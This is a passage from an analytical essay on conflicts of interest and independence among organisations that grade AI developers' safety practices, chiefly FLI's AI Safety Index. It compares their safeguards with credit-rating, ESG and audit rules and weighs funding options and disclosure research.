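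Statisticians describe partly shared errors with a correlation, here called r, which is 0 when reviewers err independently and 1 when they all make the same mistake. If each reviewer's typical error is s, the typical error of an average of n reviewers is s × √((1 + (n − 1)r)/n). For seven reviewers with a typical error of half a point, the average has a typical error of 0.19 if their mistakes are independent. If r is 0.5, that error doubles to 0.38, which makes the average less accurate than that of two independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation couldn't bring the error below 0.35.

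Nobody outside FLI knows r for this panel, but there are reasons to doubt that it's near zero. The reviewers read the same grading sheets, and several have worked together. They volunteer their time, which probably attracts people who already think AI safety is urgent. FLI's biographies describe specialists in machine learning, governance and ethics, but nobody with a career in aviation or nuclear safety and nobody known for thinking that catastrophic risk is exaggerated.

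If the reviewers all believed that developers are reckless, every grade would be lower but the ranking would be mostly unchanged. Even a slight shared preference for one company, however, could change the ranking. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 is about one step on FLI's scale, such as from a B- to a B. If all seven reviewers gave Anthropic the benefit of the doubt and graded it one step higher in each domain, that would produce nearly the whole lead, and no individual's grades would look strange.

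The reviewers' written comments don't seem to favor Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) quotes reviewers criticizing Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and lack of an independent audit. Several reviewers accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving AI, and two credited OpenAI with testing the widest range of risks. However, FLI's staff chose which comments to print.

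### What the individual grades would reveal

FLI publishes only one letter per developer in each domain, so readers can't find out which reviewers disagreed or why. Mistral's grades show that at least two did. Its overall score of 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 2.0. Its best domain, information sharing, earned a D-, which is worth less than 1.0, so the other five, all published as Fs, must add up to about 1.0 or more. The lowest mark above an F is 0.7, so at least one reviewer gave Mistral a D- or better in a domain where its published grade is an F. At least one other reviewer must have given it an F there, or the average would have reached a D-.

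Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell one reviewer's opinion from the panel's. In its key findings, the Future of Life Institute writes that panelists judged four developers' efforts "entirely inadequate". In the detailed results, one reviewer used those words, and only about Anthropic's plan, which the reviewer also called "sensible".

In the key findings, FLI similarly questions interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". One reviewer made the same argument, and FLI also advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Other reviewers may have agreed in comments that FLI didn't print. But a reviewer with a seventh of the vote can apparently supply a key finding, so a strong personal view may affect what the public hears about the index more than it affects the scores.

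With the individual grades, outsiders could recalculate the ranking without each reviewer in turn. They could see whether Revanur placed OpenAI further behind Anthropic than her colleagues did, and whether the five reviewers at institutions with SFF money favored Anthropic more than Li and Zeng did. They could also estimate r from how often the reviewers departed from the average together, although agreement might mean only that the evidence was clear. One edition has too few grades for firm conclusions, but the four editions together contain 28 sets.

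Confidentiality lets reviewers grade a company harshly without putting their students' job prospects at risk. It also helps protect groups like Encode, which has already seen how a dispute with a developer can hurt it. But confidentiality deprives reviewers of their best defense against suspicions of bias. If Revanur graded OpenAI exactly as the others did, she can't use the published grades to prove it.

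## What safeguards exist, and what would make ratings more independent

FLI is the only one of the four raters known to have published a full conflict-of-interest policy, and that policy protects FLI's own interests more than the accuracy of its grades. Credit rating agencies, ESG raters and auditors work under stricter rules, which ban some ties outright. The AI raters could adopt several of these rules cheaply. Replacing philanthropic funding is harder, because money from companies, governments or users has its own problems.

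### FLI's rules for its directors

The Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is meant for transactions that might privately benefit someone at FLI, such as hiring a company that a director partly owns. A director with a possible conflict has to tell the board, then leave the meeting while the others decide whether the conflict is real. If they decide it is, the director also can't take part in the final discussion or vote on the transaction. The minutes must record who disclosed an interest, who was present and how any vote went. Each year, directors, officers and members of board committees sign a statement listing any organization they own, run or work for that has dealings with FLI.

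These are sensible protections against self-dealing, but distorted grades are a separate risk. The policy defines a conflict as an interest strong enough to stop someone from using independent judgment in FLI's best interest. Low grades for the whole industry may help FLI's campaign for a ban, so a director who pressed for them wouldn't be acting against FLI's interest.

The policy also doesn't mention the AI Safety Index or its reviewers. The reviewers are outside volunteers, so the policy would apply to them only if FLI treated the panel as one of its committees. FLI's staff, who write the grading sheets, have a general duty to put FLI first, but the disclosure procedure names only directors, officers and committee members. Sharing a donor with another organization doesn't count as a conflict by itself, so the SFF grants to several reviewers' workplaces probably wouldn't count even if the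 policy covered the panel.

Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic shares would clearly matter if the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were buying something from Anthropic, but grading a company isn't a transaction with it. The policy also has a broader clause covering any interest that might influence a director's judgment, so the board could ask Tallinn to leave any discussion of Anthropic's grade. Victoria Krakovna, another of FLI's five listed directors, has worked as a researcher at DeepMind and was the lead author of its 2020 article *Specification Gaming*. The list gives only her role at FLI, so readers can't tell from it whether she still works for a company that FLI grades.

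The Future of Life Institute (FLI) mentions no recusals by directors, staff or reviewers in its explanation of how it produces the index. The board may never discuss the grades, in which case no director would have needed to recuse themselves. FLI could clarify this in a sentence in the next edition.

### Safeguards at the other raters

SaferAI has no known conflict-of-interest policy, although it disclosed in a footnote that it had helped G42 write the framework it later rated. According to Manifund, its advisers include Cornelia Kutterer, formerly Microsoft's senior director of EU government affairs. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. It isn't publicly known whether Kutterer plays any part in the ratings.

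The Midas Project has a rule about whose money it accepts but has no known rule about the outside interests of its staff. AI Lab Watch had neither rule, which is unsurprising for a one-person project.

Small organizations can borrow such rules. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn scientific papers, uses standards from an association of nonprofit newsrooms. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* promises a "firewall" between its coverage decisions and all its sources of revenue, and gives donors no right to review its work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, caps its income from for-profit AI developers at 10% of revenue. The cap in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf. FLI's and The Midas Project's funding rules don't address such charities.

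### Rules for credit, ESG and audits

In the United States, companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the resulting conflicts of interest. Its Rule 17g-5 forbids a registered agency to rate a client that provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. Neither the agency nor the analysts on a rating may directly own shares in the rated company. An agency also can't rate a company that it has advised on its structure or activities. Nobody who helps decide a rating may take part in sales or marketing.

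Under equivalent rules, SaferAI could not have rated G42, and FLI would have to keep its campaigners away from the grading. But the rules would probably not affect Tallinn, because the ban on owning shares covers the agency and its analysts, not its funders. Berkshire Hathaway was in a similar position as a part-owner of Moody's.

The EU adopted a regulation on ESG ratings in 2024 and has applied it since July 2, 2026. A firm that issues ESG ratings needs authorization or another form of official approval, and it can't sell consulting services through the same legal entity. It must also explain its methods and, if it combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating, disclose how much each counts. FLI could meet the weighting rule for its six domains, but not for the indicators within them.

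In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Starting in January 2028, each developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks.

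According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of advanced models, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days.

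However, the developer still hires the auditor, who may worry about being hired again next year even if this year's fee is guaranteed. The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### AVERI's proposals and its own donors

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose giving auditors access to confidential material, such as internal safety decisions, in return for meeting strict standards of independence.

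They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose such holdings. They don't propose a complete ban because many people who understand these systems used to work for the companies and still own stock. They also want public registers of auditors' interests, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and strict separation between auditing and consulting.

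Auditors in other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this limit would work for AI, because there are so few large developers. Even if a rater's income came equally from all nine companies in FLI's index, each would provide 11%.

The paper's many co-authors include Robert Trager, one of FLI's current reviewers, and Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI. They don't necessarily endorse every proposal. The standards are for auditors with access to company secrets, but the reasons for declaring interests also apply to people who grade public documents. Both FLI and SaferAI can now consult someone who has worked on the problem.

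AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched in January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, names most of the donors, including Coefficient Giving, and reports that none provides a majority of the money. The others include the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial reason to want better audits, and several unnamed current and former employees of AI developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have offered free use of their models. AVERI therefore has some of the ties it wants auditors to disclose, though it mainly does research and does not intend to become a large auditor.

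### One checklist for four raters

The table compares the AI raters on six of these safeguards. "None known" means no such rule or declaration is on public record, though a private one may exist.

| Safeguard | FLI | SaferAI | The Midas Project | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors named | Mostly; the German register names the main one | Partly; it keeps some confidential | A few | Yes, through SFF's grant list |
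| Company money refused | Yes | None known | Yes, including money from companies' leaders | None known |
| Conflict policy published | Yes, but not for the index | None known | Funding rule only | None known |
| Reviewers' interests declared | No; only a general assurance | One tie, to G42 | None known | Author declared no affiliations in 2024 |
| Individual grades published | No | Yes, with reasons | No panel | Yes; one author |
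| Advocacy separated from rating | No | No | No | No known campaign |

FLI does best on the first three rows, which cover an organization's money and management. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are more open about their grading, which the next two rows cover. SaferAI's donors are harder to identify, but its published reasons are more useful than FLI's policy for directors for judging whether a particular grade is fair. None of the three raters that campaign is known to keep its campaigning separate from its ratings.

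### Letting the rated companies pay

Philanthropic funding gives raters little access to the companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have made only limited use of confidential information, although FLI's reviewers may know some things privately. The testing group METR, by contrast, read an unredacted version of a company's safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

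A developer could pay for this kind of work and also open its files, but raters tend to be more lenient with those who pay them. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied a period in the early 1970s when Moody's charged bond issuers while S&P still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings on average. When S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

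Medicine has the most evidence on how company funding affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At the first rate, if 50 of 100 studies with other funding found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

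Companies may sponsor trials of their more promising drugs, which would explain part of this difference. But the sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often, which is harder to excuse. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so a rater paid by a developer could follow every written procedure and still be too generous.

One remedy is to pool the companies' money and have an outside organization distribute it, so that no company hires its own critic. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, run by Meridian Prime, has raised more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists, including Tallinn. The fund pays for research, not ratings. It also shows how easily voluntary funding can stop, since as of May 2026 its latest call for proposals had closed in January 2025.

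The Youth AI Safety Institute is a closer comparison because it publishes ratings. Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, launched it in May 2026 to test AI products that children use. Common Sense Media's *We're crash-testing AI* lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and several philanthropies among the institute's funders. The institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. That is roughly twenty times the total SFF has ever recommended for SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and The Midas Project.

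Common Sense Media acknowledges that the institute tests some funders' products but says it has full control over its standards and results. It also bars current employees of funders from the institute's advisory board (Common Sense Media, 2026). Former employees may serve, and Common Sense Media does not mention the waiting period that AVERI would require.

Company funding has not so far stopped the Youth AI Safety Institute from publishing a finding that ChatGPT's teen mode falls short of OpenAI's promises. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Some of Common Sense Media's ratings may predate the funding, however. The harder test will come when a funder that dislikes its rating has to decide whether to renew its funding. The institute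 doesn't publish how much each company gives, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

### Governments, levies and users

Governments can afford to examine AI developers closely, and their institutes are better placed than a nonprofit to find a hidden danger. The UK AI Security Institute has an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, and several developers let government institutes test their models. But these institutes are less free than a nonprofit to announce the dangers they find. They publish relatively little, and a new government can change their priorities.

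A compulsory levy on developers would fund ratings without letting a company choose its rater. American law already requires listed companies and brokers to pay fees that fund the oversight of financial auditors. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in Illinois, would raise $500,000 a year. That is about as much as SaferAI has received from SFF in firm grants since 2022.

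An experiment in India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), suggests that such a system can work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

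The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the payment method alone mattered. Pollution can also be measured again, unlike a judgment that a safety plan deserves a C. Still, a regulator could assign reviewers to developers and have a second panel grade a sample of the same evidence. The regulator would need protection from political pressure, or the levy would just move the conflict of interest from the company to the government.

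Users of AI have a better reason to want accurate ratings. A hospital choosing between two models gains nothing from a flattering grade, and an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But a rating is easy to copy once it is public, so most users would wait for someone else to pay for it. A rater could limit its grades to subscribers, but it would then lose the public pressure that FLI and The Midas Project want to create. Insurers may be the most realistic buyers because each could use detailed findings to set its own premiums, though they might also prefer ratings that justify charging more.

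### Does disclosure change anything?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but critics can reasonably object that it changes little. In an experiment published in the *BMJ* in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues randomly chose which peer reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* would see authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Across about 1,500 manuscripts, reviewers who saw them gave much the same ratings as those who didn't.

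Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough, so their guesses were less accurate when the incentive was disclosed.

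Readers can also overreact to funding disclosures. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that differed in quality and funding. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether the trials were rigorous or weak. Someone who dismisses SaferAI's scores because Tallinn helped pay for them may be making the same mistake.

But disclosure may also change which conflicts people accept. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. A rater that has to name every donor may likewise turn down a gift that would be embarrassing to explain. Disclosure is therefore worth having, but it works best when the rater can still refuse the money, and it doesn't replace rules about which developers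 a rater may grade.

### Changes the raters could make now

FLI could begin by asking its reviewers the questions it already asks developers about their outside testers. Each reviewer would declare any jobs, grants, shares or disputes involving a graded company in, say, the past five years, and FLI would publish the answers with the grades. Reviewers with a serious conflict involving a company would not grade it. Sneha Revanur, for example, would not grade OpenAI because it subpoenaed her group.

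This would reduce accuracy only slightly. If reviewers make independent errors of about half a point, dropping one of seven raises the typical error of their average from 0.19 to 0.20. The loss is greater in a domain with three graders, where dropping one raises the error from 0.29 to 0.35, so FLI might need to recruit a few more.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could also publish the highest and lowest grades each company received in each domain. This would show readers where the panel disagreed without identifying the reviewers. FLI already concedes that its panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", and the range of grades would help show by how much.

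Dropping the indicator for endorsing FLI's Superintelligence Statement would be easier still. It is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so it has little effect on the ranking, but it can change the grade of a developer near a cutoff. Suppose a developer scores 2.7 for information sharing with equally weighted indicators, including a zero for not endorsing the statement. Without that indicator it would score 3.0, which would add 0.05 to its overall score. For comparison, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. FLI could still report who has signed, separately from the grades.

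SaferAI's most useful change would be to name its larger donors, as Epoch AI does. If it has promised some of them confidentiality, an outside accountant could inspect the full list and state publicly whether any donor works for a rated company or owns a large stake in one. SaferAI could also decline to rate companies it has advised, or have an outsider score them.

Separating FLI's index from its campaigns would take more effort. FLI could give the index to a new organization with its own board and staff, and enough money up front to run for several years, so that FLI could no longer threaten to cut its budget. The new board would also need members who don't share FLI's views, or it might choose the same indicators and reviewers. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that a body overseeing AI auditors draw many of its board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.
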